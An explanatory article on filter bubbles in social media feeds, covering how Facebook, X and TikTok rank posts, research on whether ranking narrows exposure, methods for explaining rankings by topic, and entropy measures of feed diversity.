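# Showing People Which Topics Order Their Feed as a Remedy for Filter Bubbles

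## What is a filter bubble, and how do feeds decide what comes first?

A filter bubble is the narrowed range of information a person sees when software selects content to match their inferred interests. Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, coined the term around 2010 and popularised it in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. In his best-known example, he asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the uprising there. One friend's first page of results had prominent links about the revolution, and another's had none. Pariser argued that such selection cuts people off from information that might challenge or surprise them. The selection is also hidden, since neither friend could tell from their own page what the other saw.

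The worry has since shifted mainly to social media feeds. A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees on opening Facebook, X or TikTok. Many users do not know that software puts the list in order. One proposed remedy for filter bubbles is to tell them, by showing each person which topics put these posts at the top. Whether that could work depends on how the software orders posts and whether the ordering narrows what people see.

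### How a feed is made

Facebook and X both publish accounts of how their feeds order posts, and the two processes are broadly similar. The software gathers candidate posts, removes some, predicts what the person would do with each of the rest, and sorts them by a score computed from those predictions.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook orders posts from friends, Pages and groups. A lightweight model cuts the available posts to about 500. Further models then estimate, for instance, how likely the person is to scroll past a post or click a link in it. The inputs to these estimates, which engineers call signals, are mostly records of behaviour, such as how often the person scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past week, or how many seconds they spent on status updates in the past fortnight. A few concern subject matter, such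 as how often the person engaged with sports content in the past 30 days. A system's ranking criteria are the signals it combines to order messages, and topic is only one of them.

Posts from strangers are chosen separately. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the system gathers some of Facebook's public content and selects from it based on what and whom the person has recently followed, liked or engaged with.

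X mixes friends and strangers in one ranking. In the description that X published with the code of its "For You" feed, updated in May 2026, candidates come from the accounts a person follows and from a similarity search over everyone else's posts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and posts containing words the person has muted. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then reads the person's engagement history and outputs a probability for each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

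Final score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones.

Suppose, using invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A cooking post that a person would like with probability 0.20 and reply to with probability 0.01 scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A post about gun control that the same person would like with probability 0.05 and reply to with probability 0.06 scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65, so it appears first. The person may well prefer the cooking post, but the formula includes only how likely they are to like or reply to each post.

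The sum for each post also doesn't depend on the rest of the list. X's model scores each post separately from the other candidates, and a later step lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly. Facebook tries to avoid runs of the same format, such as several videos in a row. Neither company's account mentions a similar limit on runs of posts about one subject or from one side of an argument.

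X also reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system. Users can follow topics, but no engineer has written a rule that ranks cooking posts higher for people who like cooking. That interest is implicit in the record of what the person has read, answered and shared, so anyone who wants to tell them that cooking drives their feed has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

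### Filtering and ranking, topic and viewpoint

Filtering means choosing which messages a person sees, and ranking means choosing the order in which those messages appear. For example, an email spam filter removes a lottery announcement from the inbox. An inbox that places a note from the boss above a newsletter ranks the two messages without hiding either.

The difference between ranking posts and filtering them shrinks as the list gets longer. *The Impact of the Filter Bubble* (Gottron and Schwagereit, 2016) formally treats a ranking as a filter once it is cut off at a certain position and everything below is discarded. In the paper's simulated social network, the cutoff came after the twentieth message. In a real feed, it comes where the reader stops scrolling, and Meta acknowledges that most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session. A post in four-hundredth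 place is still available, but hardly anyone will see it. Even among the posts people reach, those near the top get more attention.

A message's topic is what it is about, and its viewpoint is the position it takes on that topic. For example, gun control is a topic, and support for a stricter gun law is a viewpoint. A feed can narrow in topic without narrowing in viewpoint, or the reverse. One person may see almost nothing but posts about guns, with both sides well represented. Another may see posts about guns, schools, taxes and football, but hear from the same party on all of them. A list of topics would show the first person that their feed is narrow, but it would make the second person's feed look balanced.

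A recommender can learn to sort people by political viewpoint without being given any political labels. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026) showed this using nearly 40,000 French Twitter users, whose left-right positions earlier work had estimated from the accounts they followed. The study trained a standard recommender only on how often each user had linked to each website. The technique, matrix factorisation, gives every user *u* and every website *i* a short list of numbers, *p_u* and *q_i*, such that the product *p_u · q_i* is close to the observed count. The recommender then suggests the websites with the highest products. Those numbers included a representation of the users' left-right positions, independent of age and gender. The users all followed many politicians, so the pattern is probably stronger in this panel than in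 the general public. Still, a feed could favour one side of the gun debate while its operator honestly gives "guns" as the reason.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

People also narrow their own view, as they did long before feeds existed. An echo chamber is the closed circle people build by choosing whom they befriend, which accounts they follow, and which newspaper they read. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) repeats a useful distinction between echo chambers, which arise when users reinforce their own interests, and filter bubbles, which arise when the system narrows the range of items it offers. Someone who follows forty accounts from their own party and reads the posts newest first is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble.

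Public debate rarely distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review, observes that people use these terms in ways that do not always match the scientific work. The confusion arises partly because a person's choices and the software's selections reinforce each other. When a person clicks on something, the software offers more of the same, which leaves fewer other things to click on next time. After a few months, nobody can tell from the feed alone how much of it the person chose.

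The distinction still matters for the remedy, because an explanation of the ranking shows people what the software did with the available posts but not how one-sided those posts already were.

### Does ranking narrow what people see?

Researchers disagree about this, partly because they measure different things. The most direct evidence for narrowing comes from audits with artificial accounts, because researchers can control the user's behaviour completely and observe how the software responds. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes an audit of short videos that used simulated viewers modelled on real people's viewing habits and counted the content categories in each stretch of 50 videos. After 800 interactions, variety had fallen by 20 per cent for one persona and by 40 per cent for another. Two personas are too few to establish a general figure, but Gottron and Schwagereit's older simulation also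 found narrowing. The messages that its agents saw shifted towards their core interests as soon as they showed a preference for certain topics.

The largest recent audit of viewpoints in a feed examined TikTok, where the "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 week-long tests. Most of the accounts spent the first day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, while neutral accounts skipped this stage. The accounts then watched whatever TikTok recommended, more than 280,000 videos in all. Both the Democratic and the Republican accounts received more content from their own side than the neutral ones did, which is what the filter bubble idea predicts. Both also still saw attacks on their own party, the Democratic accounts more often (14.2 per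 cent, against 5.8 per cent for the Republican accounts). The researchers could classify only videos with an English transcript, about a quarter of the recommendations.

Studies that use artificial accounts leave out the rival explanation, that people narrow what they see mostly through their own choices, because such accounts do not get bored, visit other websites or have friends. Early support for that explanation came from researchers at Oxford, Stanford and Microsoft, who examined the browsing records of 50,000 active American news readers from the spring of 2013. They found that search engines and social media added to ideological segregation, but that people read most of their news by going directly to outlets they already favoured.

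The best recent evidence on real users comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a study that randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 users who completed the study, several hundred also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both versions of their feed. The comparison is unusually clean because the chronological feed shows what a person's own choice of accounts yields, so the difference between the two feeds shows what the algorithm adds and removes.

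Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of the political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3 per cent in the algorithmic one. Most of the one-sidedness came from the accounts these people followed, before any ranking, and the algorithm slightly reduced it. Among Republicans and Independents, the conservative share also rose, from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. The algorithm therefore moved both groups in the same direction, whereas a filter bubble would have moved them apart. As Pariser feared, however, it promoted posts by political activists more strongly when they were from the user's own side. It also made posts from news organisations 58 per cent less frequent, a loss of information that is hardly visible in a comparison of left and right.

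Two later studies of X had similar findings. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that the "For You" feed amplified right-leaning content by more than 22 per cent for left-leaning users and cut left-leaning content by 17 per cent for right-leaning ones. This made right-leaning users' feeds more uniform, but because the algorithm tilted everyone's feed to the right, not because it matched their tastes. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of 715 American users by a team under Ziv Epstein and Michael Bernstein. People tended to follow accounts that fit the values they reported in a survey, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values. The team suspects this happens because X's formula gives replies a heavy weight. People like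 and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue with what they dislike, so an angry reply may bring them more of what provoked it.

The algorithm is still partly responsible, because what it shows people affects whom they later choose to follow. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative accounts, especially activists. At the end, their chronological feeds held 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed kept the accounts they already followed, and their political attitudes did not change measurably. A snapshot that attributes everything in the "Following" tab to free choice therefore understates the algorithm's influence. Only 24 per cent of the participants had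 been using the chronological feed at the start, and they may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not observe. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes a slower effect, in which people who write posts learn from the ranking what spreads, and this changes which posts are available to every feed.

Some of the studies most often cited against the filter bubble test whether narrow feeds change opinions, rather than how narrow feeds are. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. They found no detectable polarising effect in the short term, but could not rule out effects from long exposure or on small vulnerable groups.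 This is strong evidence about persuasion, but it doesn't show how narrow real recommendations are, because the researchers set the slant themselves.

The answer differs by platform. On TikTok, where recommendations supply nearly everything, the feed moved towards the politics that an account had watched. On X, people sorted themselves mostly through their choice of accounts, and the ranking pushed everyone in roughly the same direction. The answer also depends on how finely topics are divided. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* notes, from earlier research, that variety across broad categories can hide convergence within them. For example, a feed may keep the same share of sport but come to cover only one club. Ranking probably narrows topics on short-video feeds more reliably than it narrows viewpoints in general, but the evidence for topics comes from simulated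 viewers, and a field experiment as careful as the one on X could still overturn this conclusion.

### From seeing the criteria to acting on them

The proposed remedy, telling people why they see what they see, works only if four steps succeed. People have to see the ranking criteria. They have to understand them, including that a high place for cooking means a low place for something else. They have to estimate more accurately how narrow their feed is. Then they have to act, by reading elsewhere or changing what the software offers. If any step fails, the feed stays as it was.

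*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) reports interviews with twelve daily users of Chinese recommendation apps. All twelve had noticed, without any explanation, that their feeds repeated themselves, but noticing mostly did not lead to action. Eight just kept scrolling, and nine wanted something different but could not say what. When a prototype showed participants that their feed was 72 per cent food and fashion, one had not realised that it was "that skewed", so the figure evidently added something to the vague feeling of repetition.

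Xie and Qi, however, had deliberately made that feed narrow, with about 80 per cent of the posts coming from two or three categories. Outside the laboratory, someone first has to establish that a bubble exists, because a user with a broad feed who comes away believing that it is narrow has become less accurate. The cause of the bubble also matters, because a user who misidentifies it may choose the wrong remedy. A panel explaining the ranking might well have convinced a Democrat on X in 2023 who saw almost no conservative posts that she was in a bubble, and she would have been right. But if she had then blamed the algorithm and switched to the chronological feed, she would on average have seen even fewer conservative posts.

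## How can a system show which topics put a message at the top?

To show people which topics put a message at the top, software must identify what each message is about, estimate how much the person cares about each topic, and work out how much those interests, rather than other signals, determined the order. In *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) argued that news feeds should come with explanations, because people who do not know that software selects their news may believe they have access to all of it. They assume that the explanations can be accurate. An accurate explanation takes only arithmetic for a simple ranker but is much harder to produce for the neural networks behind the largest feeds.

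### Deciding what a message is about

The oldest way to label messages is to have people do it, as when a newspaper editor files an article under sport. Social media has too many posts for editors to label, but users create labels for their own purposes. Twitter, for example, let people sort accounts into named Lists, such as "neuroscience" or "pro-soccer". *What You Like* (Bhattacharya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that a research team built from these names in 2016. The team collected 18.1 million Lists, matched their names and descriptions to the titles of Wikipedia articles, and counted an account as an expert on a topic if at least ten Lists on that topic included it. This gave them 741,000 experts on about 11,600 topics, each topic with a name that readers can understand.

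These labels describe accounts, not individual tweets, and a chef may tweet about an election. To find the topic of a single tweet, the system compared how often a topic's experts used each noun or hashtag with how often the term appeared in all the collected tweets. A tweet scores high for cooking if its words are much more common among cooking experts than in the whole collection.

Statistical topic models can find topics without human labels. The classic one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together and each message as a mixture of topics. It might describe a post as 0.9 football and 0.1 politics. LDA outputs topics as lists of words, so someone still has to name them. Language models seem to do this well. *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (Janssens et al., 2025) cites a study in which judges often preferred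 ChatGPT's names for LDA topics to names that people had written.

Short posts cause more trouble than naming topics does. Islam (2026), in *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs*, says posts are hard to group because they contain few words, vary in wording, use sarcasm and change subject quickly. When Islam sorted tweets about veganism into clusters by their vocabulary, one cluster combined advice on folic acid for pregnant women with an insult aimed at people who eat animal products. The two had little in common besides the word "vegan." Islam then had a language model check whether the texts in each cluster belonged together, and discarded the clusters that failed.

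A language model can also label posts directly. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o proposed topics for fifteen random batches of 5,000 claims, merged the proposals into eight topics, and assigned each of 214,646 claims to at most one of them. It found that 8.5 per cent of the claims fitted none of the eight. In a feed, the software would still rank posts like these but could not explain their position by topic.

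Language models probably label topics more accurately than older methods do. In *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds* (2026), a study of climate messages, human judges accepted 67 per cent of the themes a language model assigned, against 25 per cent each for LDA and BERTopic, a newer method that groups texts by similarity of meaning. The comparison is rough, because the older methods attach several keywords or topics to each text, which are harder to mark as simply right or wrong. But *ProxAnn* (2025) points out that topic models built on language models give more readable descriptions but lack the topic shares that older methods supply, such as 0.9 football and 0.1 politics. A score that multiplies interests by shares would have to get the shares another way.

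Even people disagree about what a post is about. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), two annotators checked the labels of 583 Reddit posts about AI in education and chose the same one of 18 topics for 43 per cent of them. They agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the LDA model. When the researchers merged the topics into five broad groups, agreement rose to 62 per cent. A designer who wants dependable labels will therefore prefer broad ones, but these can hide a feed's narrowing within a category.

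### Inferring what a person cares about

An interest profile is the system's estimate of how much a person cares about each topic. The simplest way to build one is to count things like how many cooking posts the person liked or how many cooks they follow. An earlier version of the Twitter recommender counted the experts a person followed on each topic. It gave many users nearly the same interests, such as news, technology and media, because popular topics have the most experts to follow.

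Bhattacharya and colleagues replaced the count with a model of how people choose accounts. In the model, a person first picks a topic that interests them and then picks an expert on it, more often a popular one. The software works backwards from the accounts the person follows and divides the credit for each one among that account's topics:

Credit to a topic = (interest in the topic × account's popularity within it) ÷ (sum of the same product over all the account's topics)

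Suppose an account makes up 2 per cent of all List entries for cooking and 0.5 per cent of those for comedy, and the person's estimated interest in both is currently the same. Cooking then gets 0.02 ÷ 0.025, or 80 per cent of the credit, and comedy gets 20 per cent. The person's new interest in cooking is the average credit it receives over all the experts they follow. The software repeats the calculation with the new estimates until they hardly change. A catch-all topic absorbs the follows that reflect only an account's fame.

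The researchers then asked 55 Twitter users in India to each rate ten inferred interests on a five-point scale. The new method averaged 3.63 and the old count 3.57, so the refinement barely improved the ratings. About 61 per cent of the topics received a 4 or a 5, so roughly four in ten labels would have named a subject that interested the person moderately at best. One man followed Argentine footballers, and the system inferred an interest in an Argentine sports company he did not know. Others followed film stars or cricketers without wanting any news about them.

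Reactions to single posts are just as ambiguous. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) tested an experimental feed of the same name for the social network Bluesky with ten people. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they could not read, and the system recorded this as a dislike of art and design. An explanation that cited this profile would have described the software correctly but misstated the participant's interests.

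### A score that comes apart into topics

Once messages have topic shares and the person has an interest profile, a ranker can combine them by addition:

Score = Σ (interest in topic × topic's share of the message) + other signals

The other signals might include how recent the message is and how close the person is to the sender. Take someone whose interests are football 0.6, cooking 0.3 and politics 0.1, and three messages with invented values:

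| Message | Topic shares | Contribution of topics | Other signals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | football 0.9, politics 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| B | cooking 1.0 | 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| C | politics 1.0 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Message B comes first. The system could attach an item label, which is a short note on why a single message was shown. B's label could read "because you like cooking". This would be true, because cooking contributes 0.30 to B's score, and without it B would score 0.40 and rank below A.

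The label still does not explain the order. On topics alone, A would rank first, with 0.55 to B's 0.30. B ranks higher because its other signals add 0.40 and A's add only 0.10, perhaps because a close friend posted B a few minutes ago. Someone who saw only the label might conclude that the system rates their interest in cooking above their interest in football, when the reverse is true. A faithful explanation names the criteria that determined the result, so here it would have to mention the friend.

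A system can also explain a ranking by describing what would have changed it, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Message C reaches the top only if the person's interest in politics rises above 0.5, since C then scores more than 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and overtakes B. (A is one-tenth politics, so it also gains a little, but it only reaches 0.69.) The person learns that politics would need five times its present weight before C came first, and so learns more about how narrow their feed is than they would from the word "cooking".

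A single ranking has many counterfactual explanations, and the designer has to choose among them. A would also overtake B if B's other signals fell below 0.35, but that explanation is about the friend, not the topics. The numbers also depend on what the designer holds fixed. If interests have to add up to 1, more politics means less football and cooking. When those two shrink in proportion, C takes first place as soon as politics passes 0.4. Two systems could therefore give the same person different thresholds and both be accurate.

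Some people want to know what would happen if they changed a rule. Two participants in the study by Goyal and colleagues were still unsure of Pilot after reading its explanations, because these covered why a post had appeared but not what a change would do.

### Why large neural rankers do not come apart so neatly

X's score is also a sum, but its terms are based on predicted actions, so none of them corresponds to interest in a topic such as cooking. A post's subject can affect all fifteen predictions, raising some and lowering others. If a post about gun control ranks high because the person is likely to reply to it, the explanation "because you like posts about guns" would be false, even though the subject helped put the post at the top.

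Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, looked for topics in the code that X released in 2025, starting from the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to its source. The code contained 32 topic categories from X's language model, Grok, that a user could have understood, but it used them only for metrics and logging, not to order posts. It also contained 145,000 clusters, into which X had sorted about 20 million accounts by interest. These clusters helped to find and rank posts, but the release includes no explanation of what any of them means.

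Outsiders cannot recalculate X's scores either. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the code, but all were set to a default of zero, and the real values were kept elsewhere. The prediction model was also missing. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* in January 2026, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann said that the next release had moved preferences from explicit code into a trained model. The version that X published in May 2026 still includes a classifier for post categories and a topic-based source of candidate posts. A post's topic may therefore affect whether it is considered for the feed, even though the final score has no separate term for topic.

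Publishing the model and its weights would not always settle how much each topic contributed to a message's score. In the additive score, each topic contributes a fixed amount whatever else is true of the message, but a neural network can combine signals so that their effects depend on each other. Suppose a ranker gives a post 0.5 if it is political and comes from a friend, but only 0.1 if either condition fails. Removing either one lowers the score by 0.4, so the two effects add up to 0.8, more than the whole score. The Shapley value, a common convention from game theory, averages each signal's effect over the orders in which the two could be added and credits each with 0.2. Together with the 0.1 that the post would get anyway, these credits add up to 0.5, but the even split comes from the convention rather than from the ranker.

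### Explaining afterwards, or building a ranker that people can read

Engineers usually explain a neural ranker by leaving it unchanged and applying a second procedure afterwards. The procedure might delete the cooking posts from a person's history, run the ranker again and measure how far the top message falls. Or it might make many small changes to the inputs, record the resulting scores, and fit a simple additive formula that roughly reproduces them. The formula's weights then serve as the explanation.

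These methods work on almost any ranker, including one already used by millions of people. But their answers are approximations that depend on which inputs the engineers chose to vary. If someone follows twenty cooks, a ranker may still favour cooking after the software has deleted every cooking post the person liked, and the test will then understate how much the topic matters. Users can't tell a wrong explanation like this from a right one. Bhattacharya and colleagues give this as a reason not to separate the explanation from the recommendation. They warn that users may form wrong ideas about how the system works and lose trust when it behaves differently.

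The alternative is to build the ranker so that its own calculation can serve as the explanation. Pilot does this. A language model gives each post up to five topic tags, but it has no part in scoring. The user sets weights for topics, keywords or authors, and a fixed formula does the rest:

Priority = −g × ln(2 + age in hours) + sum of the weights that the post matches

The number g controls how much freshness counts, and is 1.8 in the "Balanced" setting. A one-hour-old post that matches no weights scores −1.98, and a ten-hour-old one scores −4.47. If the older post is about cooking and the user gives cooking a weight of +2, its score rises to −2.47 and it still comes second. A weight of +3 raises its score to −1.47 and puts it first. Users could work out how changing a weight would change the order without access to the company's computers.

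As Pilot ranks the posts, it records which rules each one matched, how much each weight added to its score and how much the score fell with age. The explanations come from this record, so they always describe the calculation that produced the feed. The tags can still be wrong. If the language model tags a post about a restaurant strike as "cooking", the explanation will correctly show which rule was applied, but that rule should not have applied to the post.

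Many systems are only partly readable. *Bonsai* (2025), another feed builder, has a language model rate how relevant each post is to what the user asked for. It then combines this rating with scores for engagement and recency using a weighted Borda count, a voting method that gives each post points for its position in each list. Anyone can see when relevance rather than recency put a post first, but it is much harder to establish why the language model found the post relevant.

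Readable rankers may also rank less well. Mohseni and Ragan cite research that found a trade-off between the performance of machine learning systems and their transparency. The Twitter recommender does not fit that pattern. Its 55 users rated its tweets 3.57 out of 5 on average, against 3.30 for tweets chosen by matrix factorisation, which uses lists of numbers with no plain meaning. But the test was small, and the opaque alternative in 2016 was far weaker than the models behind today's feeds. It remains unknown, at least outside the companies, how much ranking quality a feed like X's would lose by using a readable ranker.

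### Ways to display the answer

The Twitter recommender used item labels, which named the topic that had led the system to select each tweet. Each label gave the true reason a tweet was in the list, because the system selected tweets by topic. It took a person's 50 strongest interests, found the thousand most relevant tweets for each, and filled the list by taking tweets from the topics in turn, since its relevance scores were comparable only within a topic. The labels therefore explained little about a tweet's position. They also didn't show how strong the interest was, because the fiftieth topic got as many turns as the first. The 55 evaluators rated the topics and the tweets but not the labels, so the study did not test whether the labels helped anyone.

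A more general weakness of item labels as a remedy for filter bubbles is that they appear only on messages the person sees. In the worked example, the labels "cooking" on B and "football" on A would both be correct, but neither would show that a political message came last. To notice the pattern, the person would have to keep a tally while scrolling. Wolff (2021), in *Piercing the Veil*, proposed a richer label for video sites that would connect each recommendation to the past viewing that contributed most to it. This would show people how their own behaviour affected their recommendations, but still only one at a time.

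A system can show the whole interest profile so that people don't have to tally the topics themselves. A panel with football at 60 per cent, cooking at 30 and politics at 10 makes a lopsided profile easy to see, and designers can add a slider to each topic so that people can change it. But the profile is an input to the ranking, and the resulting feed can differ from it a good deal. Anyone reading this panel would expect football at the top of the feed, but in the example cooking is at the top. The panel also leaves out every signal that is not a topic.

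A map of the whole feed can show which topics appeared and which were hidden. It might draw each topic as a circle and shade the part that the person never saw, or let them zoom out from their own bubble to the rest of the network, as Wolff suggested. Of all the displays, it shows most directly what the person missed. But its designers have to decide which posts to compare the feed with. Politics may look hidden if the map covers everything on the platform, but well covered if it includes only what the person's friends posted. The map also doesn't explain why topics are missing.

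The system can show the ranked feed beside the same posts in chronological order, so the person can see which ones moved up, moved down or disappeared. This requires no topic labels or access to the model. The comparison shows the combined effect of all the ranking criteria, including the friend who lifted message B, but does not separate them. It also uses the person's own choice of accounts as the standard, so a one-sided set of accounts will look normal. A feed of recommendations, like TikTok's, hardly has an unranked version to compare with.

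A summary of what a person has read does not show how their feed was ranked. Wolff describes Balancer, a browser extension that shows a stick figure holding a block in each hand. One block grows as the person visits more conservative pages and the other as they visit more liberal ones, and the figure tilts towards the heavier side. Balancer shows political leaning, which a list of topics leaves out, and it covers reading outside any one feed. It does not show whether an algorithm or the person's own habits made the figure tilt.

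Finally, a platform can publish a general description of its ranker, as EU law requires platforms to do for their main ranking parameters. The description can include factors other than topics, such as the predicted chance of a reply. Because every user reads the same description, it can't show them how narrow their own feed is.

The little evidence on which of these displays people want comes from Pilot, which offered several of them at once. Six of the ten participants approved of transparency in principle but did not want numbers on individual posts while reading. They liked overviews much better. When one participant saw what proportion of the available posts the feed was hiding, they said, "this is showing me what my feed actually is." The sessions were short, and most participants came from science and engineering, so they may enjoy such figures more than others would. Five participants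 also told Goyal and colleagues that they would open the explanation of a post only when something looked wrong. Nothing may look wrong to someone in a comfortable filter bubble, so an explanation that appears only after a click may never reach the people it is meant for.

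## How can one tell whether people recognise the limits of what they see?

People may see an explanation of their feed and still misjudge how narrow it is. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure both the feed and what the person believes about it. Studies often measure only beliefs, and often on an easier question, such as whether people know that software orders their feed at all.

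### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A person may know that software ranks their feed, understand how it does so (for example, that a post can rank higher if they are likely to reply to it), judge correctly how narrow their own feed is, or feel well informed. Any of these can occur without the others. Someone who can explain TikTok's recommendations in detail may still be wrong about how varied their own recommendations are.

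The remedy works only if people judge their own feed correctly. They must first know that the feed is ranked, because someone who thinks it contains everything has no reason to ask what is missing. *Algorithmic Systems in the Digital Society* (Kruikemeier, Boerman and Bol, 2021) includes a review of 31 articles on personalised communication, which concluded that openness by companies doesn't automatically give people more control, since people first have to become aware of what is happening. Understanding how the ranking works matters mainly later, when people decide what to do about a narrow feed.

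People need not feel informed to recognise the limits of what they see, and that feeling can mislead them. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes research led by Jason William Burton in which participants often found the posts with the most engagement insightful. Those posts were also more likely to lead them to inaccurate and polarised beliefs.

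A narrow selection can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner had participants learn to sort artificial items into eight categories over 128 rounds. Some participants saw all the categories equally often. For others, an algorithm picked items that each learner was likely to examine closely, so some categories appeared less often. This second group tended to be overconfident, especially when they were wrong. If feeds work the same way, people with the narrowest feeds could rate themselves the best informed in a survey.

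### Measuring the feed

Exposure diversity is how evenly what a person is shown is spread over topics or over viewpoints. A common measure is normalised entropy, which Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, apply to five political stances from extreme liberal to extreme conservative:

Diversity = −Σ (p × ln p) ÷ ln n

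Here *p* is the share of articles in each category and *n* is the number of categories. The result is 0 if all the articles fall into one category and 1 if they are spread evenly across all the categories.

A feed of 100 articles might have 25 each on guns, taxes, schools and healthcare. The sum is then 1.386, or ln 4, so topic diversity is 1. If 80 of the same articles are moderately liberal, 20 are centrist, and none takes any of the other three stances, the sum for viewpoints is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500. Dividing by ln 5 (1.609) gives a viewpoint diversity of about 0.31. A list of topics would show this reader four equal bars, even though 80 of the 100 articles take the same position.

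The score depends heavily on which categories count as possible. If the list had eleven topics instead of four, the same feed's topic diversity would be 0.58. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) divides by the logarithm of the number of categories that actually appear, which raises the viewpoint score from 0.31 to 0.72. This is a reasonable way to measure how evenly a feed covers what it includes, but it suits filter bubbles badly because losing a viewpoint altogether can raise the score. A feed with 80 liberal articles, 19 centrist ones and one conservative one scores 0.49. Replacing the conservative article with another centrist one raises the score to 0.72. With the fixed list of five stances, the same change correctly lowers the score from 0.34 to 0.31.

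Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the categories are. The example would still score 0.31 if the 20 centrist articles were extremely conservative instead, though the reader would then see much more disagreement. The score is also the same whether those 20 articles come first or last. The software toolkit described in *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) therefore includes measures that take position into account. A low score could also reflect a person's own narrow tastes rather than a filter bubble, an objection that *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) raises against traditional measures.

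Researchers also have to decide which articles to count. Park examined six months of records from a mobile news app and found a category diversity of 0.84 for the articles it recommended and 0.54 for those that people opened. Much of this difference arises because people open far fewer articles than the app recommends, so it does not by itself show that they rejected the variety they were offered. Someone who picks five articles at random from a large feed split evenly over five categories will get one from each less than 4 per cent of the time, so their choices will nearly always look narrower than the feed.

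To correct for this, Park repeatedly drew random samples from each person's recommendations, each containing as many articles as that person had opened. Among users with at least five clicks, the average difference in diversity shrank to 0.03, and among those with at least ten it was close to zero. Some narrowing remained on a different measure. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, the largest category's share was about 7 percentage points higher in the clicks than in the matched recommendations.

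The recommendations were also a small part of what people read. Where Park could compare clicks with that day's recorded list of recommendations, only 11 per cent were on articles in the list, and people opened most articles from headline sections. If researchers measure how varied the recommendations are but ask people how varied their news is, the measurement and people's answers can differ without either being wrong.

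### Measuring the gap

Recognition here means that a person's estimate of how diverse their feed is moves closer to its measured diversity.

Suppose the reader in the example rates the feed's diversity of viewpoints at 4 out of 5. Rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, this rating is 0.75. The measured diversity is 0.31, so the gap is 0.44. The reader then sees a chart of the viewpoints and lowers the rating to 2, or 0.25 when rescaled. The gap shrinks to 0.06, and the reader now slightly underestimates the feed's diversity.

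Treating ratings and entropy as the same scale is a crude convention, since nothing makes "4 out of 5" equivalent to an entropy of 0.75. A feed divided equally between moderate liberals and moderate conservatives scores only 0.43 on the five-stance measure, but many people would call it balanced. The choice of formula can also reverse the result. With Park's version, the measured value would be 0.72, and the gap would grow from 0.03 to 0.47. The same chart and the same change of mind would then count as evidence that the chart had misled the reader. Researchers should therefore choose the formula before they see the answers.

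A better question would ask people to estimate shares, such as how many of their last 20 political articles were liberal. Researchers could then compare these estimates with the record, viewpoint by viewpoint. They should not compare only the entropy of the estimates with the entropy of the record, because a person who believes that their feed is 80 per cent conservative and 20 per cent centrist, when it is really 80 per cent liberal and 20 per cent centrist, would have a gap of zero. Estimating shares is harder than ticking a box, though, and some of the error will come from poor memory or trouble with percentages.

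With either method, a lower rating does not by itself show that people recognise the limits of what they see. If a feed's measured diversity is 0.95 and a reader lowers their rating from 4 to 2 because of a chart, the gap between the rating and the measurement grows from 0.20 to 0.70. If everyone in a study has a narrow feed, researchers cannot distinguish people who have learned to judge their feeds from people who have simply become more suspicious of them.

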